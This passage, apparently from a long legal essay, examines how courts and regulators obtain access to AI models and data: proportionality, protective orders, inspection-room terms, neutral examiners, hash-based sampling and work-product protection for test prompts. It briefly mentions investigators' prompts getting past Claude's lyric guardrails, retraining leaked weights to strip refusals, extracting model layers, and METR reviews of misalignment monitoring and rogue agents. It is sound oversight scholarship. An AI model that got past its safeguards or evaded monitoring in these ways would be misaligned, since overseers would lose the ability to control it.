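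It would be better to use the baseline as a guaranteed minimum and ask whether each further item's benefit justifies its risk. This would require comparing benefit and risk in common units, but judges already make such comparisons informally.

The other difficulty is measurement. The cost of recreating something is a poor guide to its value as evidence. A frontier model's weights would be very expensive to recreate, even in a case where they prove nothing, while a newspaper could not recreate chat logs of what real users asked in 2023 at any cost. The producing party also supplies most of the information about risk and has a reason to exaggerate that risk. Cen and colleagues do not report trying the formula on real estimates from litigants. For now, the formula is more useful as a list of questions than as a calculation.

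### Does proportionality stop abuse or protect the wealthy?

According to US Courts (2014), the 2015 amendment grew out of a 2010 conference at Duke University that the federal rules committee organized to find cheaper and faster ways to resolve lawsuits. The Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015) records that the proposal drew more than 2,000 public comments, including many complaints that the factors were ambiguous.

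Supporters of tighter limits say that a plaintiff can demand huge amounts of material at little cost and push a company into settling a weak case. The business group Lawyers for Civil Justice brought a survey of large companies to the Duke conference. In major cases that went to trial in 2008, the companies produced an average of nearly five million pages each, of which fewer than 5,000 became exhibits. The gap is partly due to how discovery works, since lawyers read many documents to find the few they need and nobody can identify those few in advance. The companies answering the survey also had an interest in the result.

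A larger study found much lower costs in ordinary cases. Emery Lee and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed lawyers in civil cases that closed in late 2008. In cases with some discovery, the median cost of the whole case was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. Discovery cost 1.6 percent of what was at stake for the median plaintiff and 3.3 percent for the median defendant. *Disproportionate Response*, an article critical of the amendment, questions whether excessive discovery was ever a widespread problem.

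The two surveys are compatible because discovery is cheap in most cases and extremely expensive in a few. Disputes over access to AI systems will often be among the expensive ones, so the low medians are a weak guide to their cost. Neither survey measured the cost of decompressing logs or building a secure environment to inspect a model. A 2012 RAND study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras found that review, mainly by lawyers, accounted for 73 percent of the cost of producing electronic documents. Software can now do much of that work, so older claims about burden may be badly out of date.

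Critics worry that the proportionality limits favor wealthy parties. A wealthy developer can pay engineers to describe the burden and lawyers to argue about it, while an individual plaintiff has trouble challenging either. Low financial stakes can also count against someone who lost one job or one insurance claim. The rulemakers anticipated some of these concerns in their note, which says that a party's wealth does not justify unlimited requests against it, but also that money is only one measure of a case's importance.

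The OpenAI litigation gives both sides some support. The newspapers first requested 1.4 billion conversations, 70 times the number they eventually accepted, so limits were clearly useful. But by their account, getting discovery from OpenAI took at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on its AI litigation in 2024. A rejected job applicant with an equally good argument about proportionality would probably have had to give up. A clearer test would help such a plaintiff only if it also shortened the dispute.

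### When a risk has harmed no one yet

A regulator examining a model before it causes harm has no amount in controversy to consider, because nobody has claimed damages. The maximum fine is a poor substitute, since it usually depends on the company's size or a fixed limit in the law rather than on how dangerous the model is.

Expected harm, meaning the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do, seems like the natural replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an examination costs $2 million and would halve the chance of a $10 billion accident. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the examination prevents $5 million in expected harm and is worth the cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it prevents only $50,000, far less than it costs. The regulator usually wants to examine the model because it doesn't know which probability is closer to the truth. Requiring it to prove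 the probability first would bring back the circular problem of needing the examination's results to justify the examination.

A more workable test would rely on facts the regulator can establish beforehand, such as how severe the harm could be, how many people the system could affect, whether anyone could undo the damage, and how much the examination would reduce the uncertainty. Rule 26 leaves room for this approach because it makes the importance of the issues a factor in proportionality. The rulemakers have recognized in their notes since 1983 that disputes over matters such as free speech and employment practices can be far more important than the money involved.

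Severity can't be the only consideration, because a regulator could imagine a way for almost any frontier model to cause a catastrophe, and that would justify any burden. The regulator should also have to give a reason for concern about the particular model, such as a worrying test result, an incident with a similar system, or a new capability that nobody outside the company has tested. These are much easier to show than the probability of a catastrophe.

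Scheindlin's five tapes are a good precedent for requesting access in stages. A regulator could begin with something inexpensive, such as a few days of queries and the developer's existing test results, and ask for deeper access only if those did not settle the question. The cost of the first stage would also be a better basis for estimating the cost of the second than the developer's prediction. A clean result from a short test is weak evidence that a rare failure will not happen, so the regulator should decide in advance which results would justify going further. Otherwise, the developer will treat any clean first stage as the end of the matter.

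The legal standard would also depend on where the regulator is. American courts rarely block an agency's demand for documents because of cost, as *FTC v. Texaco* shows. The EU's general principle of proportionality is stricter. In *Fedesa* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that authorities choosing between appropriate measures must use the least onerous. OpenAI's unsuccessful argument in New York would therefore be stronger against the AI Office. Before demanding a model's weights, the office would need to explain why it could not answer the same question with queries or with tests on the developer's own machines.

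## Protecting trade secrets, private data and security during an examination

Even a proportionate request can expose a developer's secrets to people who might misuse them, so courts usually attach conditions to access. These conditions also help the requesting party, because a developer has less reason to refuse when only a few named people can see its code, and a judge who trusts the safeguards can order more access.

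### No absolute protection

Federal law does not let a company withhold evidence just because it is a trade secret. In *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979), the Supreme Court noted that orders forbidding any disclosure of trade secrets are rare, and that judges more often allow disclosure only to lawyers.

In 1985 a federal judge in Delaware ordered Coca-Cola to disclose its formulas under a protective order. Bottlers had asked for them in a dispute over whether their contracts for Coca-Cola syrup also covered Diet Coke, and the judge needed to know what was in the two drinks to decide whether they were the same product. Only two people at the company knew the most secret part of the Coca-Cola recipe, and the only written copy was in a bank vault. Coca-Cola refused to comply, and the judge later sanctioned it.

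Rule 26(c)(1)(G) allows a judge to order that a trade secret stay hidden or that a party reveal it "only in a specified way". Courts generally apply it in steps:

1. The holder shows that the information really is secret and that disclosure could harm it. This usually takes a sworn statement explaining who could use the information and how.
2. The requesting party shows that the information is relevant and that it needs the information to prove its case.
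3. The judge weighs the need against the harm and, if the need is greater, sets conditions that reduce the harm.

Protective conditions reduce the harm that must be weighed against the need for an examination. Showing source code to two outside experts in a locked room is much less harmful than giving it to a rival, so the developer should have to explain what harm would remain under the proposed conditions. OpenAI's privacy objection to producing its chat logs failed largely because the company had not explained this.

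### What a protective order contains

Most protective orders sort material into tiers. The Northern District of California, where many of the AI copyright cases are, publishes a model order for cases involving patents and trade secrets. Under its lowest tier, "Confidential", the opposing company's staff can see material if they need it for the case. Under "Attorneys' Eyes Only", outside lawyers and approved experts can see it, but the opposing company generally can't. Source code has its own tier, with extra rules for inspection.

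Before an expert sees anything in the upper tiers, the developer learns the expert's name, employer and recent clients, and has a chance to object. This is reasonable, since an expert might also be consulting for a competitor. But many qualified people have worked for the industry, so if any past connection were disqualifying, a developer could exclude most of the experts its opponent might hire. A judge should therefore ask the developer to identify a specific conflict.

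Some orders also restrict what people can do afterwards, because people cannot choose to forget what they have read. The model order bars anyone who has seen the other side's technical secrets from helping to write patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec* (1992), a federal appeals court kept a company's in-house lawyer from seeing a competitor's secrets because of the same concern. He would have had to keep advising his employer on contracts and marketing without drawing on what he had learned.

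An AI version of this bar might keep an expert from working on competing models for a year or two. A long bar would drive away the best experts, because they earn their living by building and testing models. The EU's rules for viewing the Commission's file include a lighter alternative that only requires outside advisers to report such jobs.

The definitions in a protective order can matter as much as the tiers. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, visual artists are suing several companies over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The two sides disagreed only on the meaning of "source code" in their protective order. The artists wanted it to mean human-readable programming instructions. The companies wanted it to also cover comments, revision histories, formulas, engineering specifications and schematics, when disclosing them would create a substantial risk of serious harm that lesser protections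 could not prevent. Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the US District Court for the Northern District of California chose the broader definition in the *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), reasoning that material describing code can be as sensitive as the code itself.

That is often true, but it moves some design documents from ordinary production into the inspection room. Those may be the documents a requesting party most needs to understand a system. Neither definition clearly covers a model's weights, which are numbers rather than instructions. Cisneros left the parties to work out how to produce data about the models, given its size and format. An order for an AI examination should give weights their own category.

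### Inside the inspection room

Lawyers in patent cases have long inspected source code on isolated computers, and AI litigants have extended the practice to training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors accused the company of copying books to train its Claude models. In February 2025 the two sides proposed detailed terms to the judge, in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025):

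- Inspectors work in a secure room at Anthropic's San Francisco offices, or at another secure site it chooses, from 9 to 5 on business days. After the first visit, they give at least five business days' notice.
- The computer has no internet connection. It comes with the programming language Python and four packages for handling tables, numbers and text. Inspectors can ask for other software, but for licensed tools they must pay for them and supply them five days ahead, and Anthropic may object.
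- Phones, cameras and drives stay outside. Anthropic can provide a computer for notes, in which inspectors may list files but not copy their contents.
- Everyone who reviews the data signs a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic gets their names three days before their first visit. They show government identification and sign a log every day.
- Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorized recording, copying or transmission.
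- To take out an excerpt for a court filing, inspectors save it in a folder called "Print Request", with its file path and line numbers. Anthropic then has five business days to produce it or object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If the two sides cannot agree, the inspectors can go to the judge.

These terms protect the data well, and a party with time and money can work with them. But the waiting periods add up, so a dispute over a single excerpt could take more than a week to reach the judge.

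The inspectors also reveal a good deal about their case, because every print request shows Anthropic which passages they consider important. The stipulation protects their notes from Anthropic's lawyers but has no rule on whether the computer may record their searches. The EU regulation is better on this point because it allows the Commission to have a provider turn off such logging.

The four software packages listed in the *Bartz* terms are suitable for searching text, but not for running a frontier model. Inspecting a model in a secure room would require powerful processors, software for reading the model's activations, and probably a minimum speed. A party that copied the *Bartz* terms into a request for model access could therefore get into the room but be unable to examine the model.

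### Who should do the searching

At the start of the *New York Times* case, OpenAI's lawyers refused to share information about the model "on commercial grounds", as Cen and colleagues recount. OpenAI later let the newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines, but their work on one of them was lost.

The two sides then disagreed about what had been lost and why. The newspapers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI had recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or many of the file names. Without those, they could not tell where in the training data each result had come from. They said they had no reason to think the loss was deliberate. OpenAI replied that a settings change the newspapers had requested caused the problem, and that the drive was only meant for temporary storage.

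Whoever was at fault, the newspapers had to redo the work on a machine they did not control, with data whose layout OpenAI knew far better. When they turned to mass requests for admission instead, OpenAI objected that they should have negotiated before asking a court to compel so many answers. The two sides seem to have settled on having OpenAI run searches that the newspapers specify, and they could probably have started there.

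A developer should normally run searches of its own training data, because it knows the format, has the hardware and can fix its own mistakes. This also keeps most of the data away from outsiders. However, the developer has little reason to search hard for evidence against itself.

*Andersen* offers a partial solution. The US District Court for the Northern District of California left the producing party in charge of searching its email and other electronic records, but required it to disclose the search terms, date limits and sources. If the other side doubts that the terms are adequate, the producing party must report how many hits the terms returned. On request, it must also disclose its recall, which is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

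The same idea would work for training data. Suppose the newspapers can show from a public web archive that 1,000 of their articles were in one of OpenAI's datasets. If OpenAI's search finds 850 of them, its recall on those articles is 85 percent. Recall on articles that other sites had reposted or shortened would probably be lower, so the test set should include some of those.

Sometimes the requesting party has a good reason to run the search itself, such as when its search terms would reveal its legal strategy. In that case, the order should specify who makes backups and forbid changes to the machine without written notice. The *Bartz* terms, which the parties filed less than three months after OpenAI's machine lost its data, do not require backups.

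### What is different about AI

Protective orders work partly because lawyers return or destroy what they received when the case ends, and a party that breaks the rules can be made to pay. Confidential information can still leak by mistake, as it did in the patent fight between Apple and Samsung. Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the confidential terms of Apple's license with Nokia in an expert's report, which then reached Samsung employees. In 2014 the judge ordered the law firm to pay the legal costs of about $2 million that Apple and Nokia had incurred over the leak.

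#### Copied weights

Money would do little to repair a leak of model weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model, copy it again and retrain it to remove its refusals. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta had no way to get them back.

The weights of a closed frontier model should therefore stay on the developer's machines or somewhere equally secure. Examiners can send their analyses in and take limited results out, much as the *Bartz* inspectors can search data they cannot carry away. This argument is about copying, so it does not justify refusing inspection altogether, and it does not apply to a model whose developer has already published the weights.

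#### Answers that could train a rival

An examiner's query results can also have commercial value, because developers can train one model on another's answers, a method called distillation. In 2023, a Stanford team trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. More detailed outputs can reveal parts of the model itself. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used probability information from OpenAI's interface to recover a complete layer from each of two smaller OpenAI models for under $20.

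How much a competitor could gain from a model's outputs depends on the request. Scores for 2,000 pairs of job applications would reveal very little, whereas 20 million ChatGPT conversations would make a valuable training set. A protective order can forbid anyone to train a model on the outputs and require that the outputs stay on a controlled machine and be deleted afterwards. A developer that still wants a strict limit on the number of queries should explain what a competitor could learn from the outputs under those terms.

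#### Dangerous findings

Trade-secret law mainly protects the company from harm. But if an examiner finds prompts that get a model to help design a pathogen, publishing those prompts could harm the public, even if the prompts have no commercial value.

The usual confidentiality tiers are a poor fit for transcripts that contain dangerous instructions, because an attorneys'-eyes-only label would let lawyers read instructions they don't need to see. It would be better to restrict the full transcripts to a few vetted experts and give the lawyers and judge a written finding about what the model could do and how easily. Security researchers who find a software flaw often tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The same practice could work for a flaw in a safeguard that the developer can repair, but probably not for a dangerous ability in a model whose weights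 are already public.

Someone other than the developer should decide which findings count as dangerous. Otherwise, the developer could call any embarrassing result dangerous.

#### People who are not in the case

Chat logs and training data contain information about people who have no lawyer in the dispute. Because de-identified logs can still reveal who someone is, an order can forbid attempts to identify users and require inspectors to report any accidental identification. It should also cover personal information that a model has memorized and repeats during testing, which the parties may not have expected to produce.

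### Do companies overuse secrecy?

Rebecca Wexler, who studied trade secrets in criminal cases, argued in 2018 that courts protect them more heavily against requests for evidence than trade-secret law itself would. She thought that even the goal of encouraging innovation could not justify withholding the evidence completely. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that proprietary algorithms resist discovery and scrutiny, so intellectual property can prevent civil rights law from dealing with discrimination by software. In a later article with Charles Graves, Katyal wrote that companies learn they can stall requests by labeling embarrassing information a trade secret.

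Cofone and Strandburg (2026) set out the economic argument in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. Secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by stopping competitors from copying an invention before its creator has earned back the investment. This protection is normally limited, because competitors can invent the same thing independently or take the product apart to see how it works. But a decision-making system that a company runs on its own servers may be almost impossible to reverse-engineer, so secrecy could last far longer than it needs to. Innovators can often recover their costs in other ways, such as by being first to market. When a government pays a company to build a custom system, the price already covers the development.

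Companies also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of this only under fairly narrow conditions. People must be able to change the trait the system measures, the change must be worth the effort, and it must improve their score without making them better qualified. A job applicant can add a keyword to a résumé but cannot change the developer's training data. Where gaming is a real risk, an auditor can still examine details withheld from applicants.

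One proposal is to start with error rates, which a company can disclose without revealing how its system works. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, the company would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. This could help plaintiffs who can't justify a request for information without already having some of it, since the first disclosure would supply a reason for the second. But calculating error rates requires knowing which decisions were wrong, which is hard in hiring because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed.

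Developers can reply that these arguments fit hiring and sentencing tools better than frontier models. A training technique may be one of the few things that separate a leading laboratory from its competitors, and an expert who reads about it can't unlearn it. The requesting party may also be a competitor or have ties to one. Elon Musk, for example, sued OpenAI while running a rival AI company. The risk also grows with the number of cases. One carefully supervised inspection may be safe enough, but a developer facing dozens of lawsuits could have hundreds of outsiders passing through its inspection rooms.

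These are good reasons to set strict conditions and to keep weights and training methods on the developer's premises, but weaker reasons to refuse all access. Cen and colleagues report that in the lawsuit over Meta's Llama models, the writers who sued alleged that Meta kept its training data secret to avoid scrutiny by the people whose work it had copied. Meta said it did so for competitive reasons. Both could be true, because a list of copied books would interest competitors as well as the people who wrote the books. A judge doesn't need to decide which motive was stronger if outside lawyers can see the list and competitors cannot.

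### What confidentiality costs the public

A protective order can satisfy both parties while leaving the public uninformed. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a court could stop a newspaper from publishing information it had obtained through discovery. The public has a stronger right to see evidence once a party uses it to ask a judge to decide the case, and a party that wants it sealed generally has to give the judge convincing reasons.

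Sealing can also be temporary. The source code of New York's DNA program, FST, was under a protective order when an expert first examined it. The news organization ProPublica asked the court to lift the order, and the judge did so in October 2017. ProPublica then published the code, so anyone could check it.

Outside reviews of AI companies usually have no judge to make that decision. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published three reviews of Anthropic in the fall of 2026. In each, Anthropic had the right to redact information.

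The first came out in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The underlying evidence stayed confidential, including examples left out of the public report that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could learn that these examples existed and that they counted against the monitoring, but could not judge how bad they were.

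Redactions had a much greater effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

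Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways. Outside experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, because they might interpret it differently, but here they had to rely on METR's interpretation.

The third review is harder to defend as protecting secrets. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly,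 "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

That caveat probably wouldn't have helped a competitor train a better model, but it would have helped the public a good deal because it showed that Anthropic itself was unsure which side of the line it was on.

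Confidentiality does not always limit an examination this much. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may partly explain the difference. An examiner can often say whether a company controls its agents without revealing how it builds them, but evidence about how fast its research is moving tends to consist of the research itself.

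In court, a company would have to justify its redactions to a judge instead of deciding for itself what to redact. A regulator could have redactions reviewed by a neutral official with enough technical knowledge to tell a secret training method from a merely embarrassing estimate. The official could also set an expiry date for each redaction, since a technique that gives a developer an advantage now may be common knowledge a year later.

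## Conducting the examination: who asks, how samples are drawn, what is recorded

An examination that satisfies every rule on relevance, burden and secrecy can still fail to convince anyone. The developer will say that the examiner was biased, used the wrong settings or kept testing until something went wrong. The order granting access can prevent many of these objections by specifying who runs the tests and what they must record.

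### Who should ask the questions

In most American lawsuits, each side hires its own expert. An expert who will testify has to give the other side a signed report of their opinions and the reasons and data behind them, and can then expect a deposition. A party can also hire a consulting expert who never testifies, and the other side normally can't find out what that expert did. A plaintiff could therefore have one expert explore a model in private and another run the tests for the court. But the two sides' paid experts can test the same model in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, leaving a judge without technical training to choose between them.

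Evidence Rule 706 allows the judge to appoint a neutral expert instead. The parties can suggest names, either side can depose and cross-examine the expert, and in most civil cases they share the cost as the judge directs. In *Oracle v. Google*, a dispute over the Android phone software, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl to assess damages independently. Such appointments are rare. In a 1993 study by Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging, only 20 percent of the federal trial judges who replied had ever made one. They may be rarer still for AI, because many qualified testers have ties to developers. A jury may also give the court's own expert extra weight, which makes that expert's mistakes harder to correct.

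A judge can appoint a special master under Civil Rule 53 to manage the process rather than testify about the result. The master can question witnesses and rule on disputes as they arise, and the parties can take objections to the judge. Daniel Garrie, a specialist in computer evidence, was the special master in the privacy litigation that followed Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2022 he asked two Facebook engineers where the company kept its data on users, and one answered that he didn't believe any single person could say. A master with technical knowledge might have helped the newspapers suing OpenAI when their search results disappeared from its machine, by investigating the cause straight away.

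A regulator's expert can start work before anyone sues. The EU's independence rules cover the expert's ties to the industry, but the expert also needs enough access to do the job. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few evaluators embedded in companies, who have a lot of access, to a large body of outside auditors, who have more independence but less access. Legal compulsion should weaken this trade-off, because an examiner with an order does not depend on the company's goodwill for access.

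In a large contested case, it would probably be best for the parties' experts to write the tests and for a neutral person to run them on the developer's equipment and keep the log. Neither side could then quietly drop a result, and the developer would not see its opponent's prompts as they came in. In a small case, the neutral person's fee would be hard to justify, so one expert keeping a complete log would have to do.

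### A pattern from medical examinations

Civil Rule 35 covers a situation somewhat like testing a model. It lets a court order a party to undergo a physical or mental examination when that person's condition is in dispute, for instance after a car accident. The order must name the examiner and specify the "time, place, manner, conditions, and scope" of the examination.

Rule 35 applies to people, so nobody could use it directly to examine a model. But a judge who orders an inspection under Rule 34 can attach the same terms, and three features of Rule 35 are worth copying.

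Courts can limit the scope of an examination. In *Schlagenhauf v. Holder* (1964), a bus had hit the back of a truck, and the trial court ordered nine medical examinations of the bus driver, including psychiatric ones. The Supreme Court overturned the order. It indicated that the evidence might have supported an eye examination, but found nothing to justify the others. A judge could similarly allow a test of whether a hiring tool marks down older applicants without allowing a search for every kind of bias.

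Rule 35 also requires a detailed written report with all test results, including those that hurt the side that asked for the examination. The examined person can demand to see the report.

Finally, someone who asks for the examiner's report must hand over any reports they have or can get of other examinations of the same condition. Under the same rule, an AI developer that wanted the examiner's findings on age bias would have to produce its own tests for age bias. This seems fair, and it would discourage a developer from attacking the examiner's method while withholding a similar result of its own.

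A doctor can rely on the patient being the same person from one hour to the next. An order to query a model has to pin down more:

- **Version.** One product name can cover several models, so the order should identify the exact one. The developer can record a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the numbers change, before and after the tests.
- **System instructions.** The same model can behave very differently under another customer's instructions. In a hiring case the examiner needs the text the employer used.
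- **Filters.** Many products run separate programs that block certain prompts or answers. The examiner should leave them on to find out what users could have seen, and have them off to find out what the model itself can do.
- **Settings.** These include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer, as well as the amount of reasoning, access to the web and any memory of earlier chats.
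- **Number and speed of queries.** The order should set a total and, as EU access decisions can, a minimum speed.
- **Repeats.** If a prompt produces a copied passage one time in five, a single attempt will miss it 80 percent of the time. Ten attempts will catch it at least once 89 percent of the time. Even at a temperature of zero, a large model on shared hardware can give different answers, so the order should fix the number of repeats in advance.
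- **Records.** The log should hold every prompt and complete answer with its time and settings, and also the refusals and error messages. The order should say who keeps it.

The examiner can also run the same small set of prompts at the start and end of each day. A sudden change in the pattern of answers would suggest that somebody had altered the system.

### Drawing a sample that both sides can check

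When the evidence consists of past outputs, the examiner must choose which ones to read. The most careful method so far comes from *Disney v. Midjourney*, in which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. accuse an image generator of copying their characters. The two sides agreed on the method, and Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin approved it in two orders in August 2026. One order covers images that subscribers made privately in Midjourney's "stealth mode", and the other covers public images.

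The discovery lawyer Kelly Twigger, in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, goes through the orders provision by provision. Midjourney stores each prompt and its results as a "job" with a unique ID. The sampling then works as follows:

1. The parties agree on a group of keywords for each character or set of related characters.
2. Midjourney searches its database for those keywords and lists every job that matches.
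3. It runs each job's ID through SHA-256, a public function that turns any input into a fixed-length code. The same ID always gives the same code, but the codes look random.
4. It sorts the codes and produces the 385 jobs with the lowest ones. If a group has fewer than 385 jobs, it produces them all.
5. Responsible staff sign a certification that they followed the method and left nothing out except under the agreed rules.
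6. Midjourney also hands over a list of every eligible job ID with its code, but without the prompts or images.

The final step lets the studios rerun the draw by computing and sorting the codes themselves, so they can confirm that they received the right 385 jobs. The list also gives them the total number of eligible jobs, which they need to turn a percentage into a count. If they know of a job that should be on the list but isn't, they can show that the search missed it.

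Jobs with the same prompt count separately, because 10,000 subscribers typing the same words made 10,000 sets of images. Each job comes with more than 20 data fields, including whether Midjourney's moderation system flagged it and which earlier job it came from. The link to the earlier job can show how many attempts a subscriber needed to get a picture. For public jobs, Midjourney first had to report all the matching prompts, so the studios could see the whole population before the image files arrived. The studios can also ask for specific files outside the sample if the public links no longer work.

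OpenAI's logs are a useful contrast. In *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, one of the newspaper cases, the court ordered OpenAI to generate two simple random samples of its consumer logs. Random selection is sound in principle, but the requesting party has to trust whoever runs it. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), a shorter article by Twigger, points out that the process gave the newspapers no way to verify how OpenAI chose the 20 million conversations in the later sample. If the newspapers had had a list of eligible IDs and codes, they could have checked the sample the day it arrived for the substitutions they now complain about.

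The Midjourney method can still miss relevant jobs because it samples only from those that match the keywords. A request for "a tall villain in a black helmet" may not appear in the Darth Vader group, so the sample can only show how common the character is among jobs that matched.

The draw is also predictable to anyone who already has the IDs. Before agreeing to the method, a developer could try several public functions, compare the samples they would give, and propose the function with the most flattering sample. There is no sign that Midjourney did this. A future order could prevent it by requiring the developer to deliver the list first. The judge would then pick a random number for the developer to add to every ID before computing the codes.

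### Where 385 comes from

The number 385 is the answer to a standard formula for estimating a percentage:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / e²

The symbols are the same as in the *Concord* formula, except that the margin of error e is now in percentage points instead of a share of the figure being estimated. Nobody knows the true share p beforehand, so statisticians use the value that requires the largest sample, which is 0.5. With a margin of five percentage points, the calculation is:

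n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.16

Rounding up gives 385. If 70 percent of the sampled jobs show Darth Vader, the share in the whole group is probably between 65 and 75 percent.

The formula leaves out the size of the population, which hardly matters for large groups. A sample of 385 estimates the percentage about as well for 50 million jobs as for 50,000, but the same margin covers many more images in the larger group. Twigger calculates that 70 percent of 50,000 is 35,000, give or take 2,500, whereas for 50 million the margin is 2.5 million either way. The parties agreed not to argue that the sample is unrepresentative, though Midjourney can still dispute whether any particular image infringes.

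#### Rare events

A margin of five percentage points is fine for something that happens 70 percent of the time and nearly useless for something that happens 1 percent of the time. At the 1 percent rate, a sample of 385 would contain about four examples. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 percent, or between about 140,000 and 1.3 million images in a group of 50 million.

Questions about a small subset have the same problem. Twigger cites an example from document review in which a sample of 383 documents contains only eight of the kind that matters, so the estimate ranges from 35 to 97 percent. One gets that range if six of the eight have the feature in question.

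A finding of no failures is the result most open to misuse. Suppose an examiner runs 385 random trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁸⁵. That chance is 5 percent when p is 0.0078, so the clean result is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 0.8 percent, which could mean almost 390,000 failures in a group of 50 million. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

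The rule also gives the number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, an examiner needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. Relevant records were similarly rare in *Concord v. Anthropic*, which is why the court needed such a large sample.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the use that matters. Asking the same question 30,000 times shows how reliably the model answers that question and very little else. A random sample of ordinary chats may include no one trying to get help with a weapon, in which case it can't show how the model would treat such a person.

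An examiner can look for rare failures more efficiently than by enlarging a random sample. One way is to take more records from places where failures are likely, such as jobs that the developer's own moderation system flagged, and correct for this when estimating the overall rate. Another is to test the system with prompts designed to cause failures. The results can show that a failure is possible, but they do not directly show how often users would encounter it. The plaintiff's expert will be tempted to present these results as a failure rate, and the developer's expert will be tempted to present a small random sample as proof of safety.

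### Must examiners disclose their own prompts?

If an examiner reports 12 copied passages, the developer will want to know whether it took 15 prompts or 15,000 to get them. The examiner may not want to say, because the failed prompts show what the lawyers suspected. American law protects work product, the material a party prepares for a lawsuit, and gives especially strong protection to anything that reveals a lawyer's thinking.

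#### Two answers in *Tremblay*

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint as a sign that OpenAI had trained on them. OpenAI asked for the tests that had not worked and for the account settings used in all the tests.

In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the plaintiff authors to hand over everything. Maatman, Donoho and Spurlock explain in *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking* that he regarded the test results as bare facts. He thought that even if the results were work product, the plaintiffs had waived the protection by putting so many of them in the complaint. The plaintiffs argued that OpenAI could question ChatGPT itself, but Illman answered that OpenAI could not replicate their results without the exact prompts and settings.

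Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overruled him that August. Lawyers had written the prompts, so in her view the prompts revealed how those lawyers thought ChatGPT should be questioned. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026), the plaintiffs had to disclose the prompts and outputs behind the results in their complaint, but not the negative tests.

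Illman was right that nobody can check a test without the prompt and settings. That is a good argument for disclosing the tests a party relies on, but a weaker one for disclosing abandoned tests, because the developer mostly needs to know how many there were.

#### Counting attempts in *Concord*

In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ended up close to that position. Judge van Keulen refused Anthropic's request for all of the music publishers' undisclosed prompts. The publishers had already produced about 4,700 records that they relied on, and she considered the request too broad. But she left Anthropic free to make a narrower request.

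It did so after the publishers said they would use their investigators' successes to show that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics had failed. Van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver" of the publishers' protection (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Because they had put their successes forward, they had to let Anthropic ask about their other attempts. She ordered them to disclose how many prompts from a defined set they had submitted, how many produced lyrics, and how many triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed, according to the same site's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025).

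Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) reports that in December 2025 van Keulen went further and let Anthropic have the prompts from tests that investigators ran after the lawsuit began, whether or not the prompts had succeeded. The lawyers' own prompts and those from before the suit stayed private. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production* (2026) explains that she thought the ratio of successes to failures would be enough for cross-examination about the earlier tests.

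#### Later rulings
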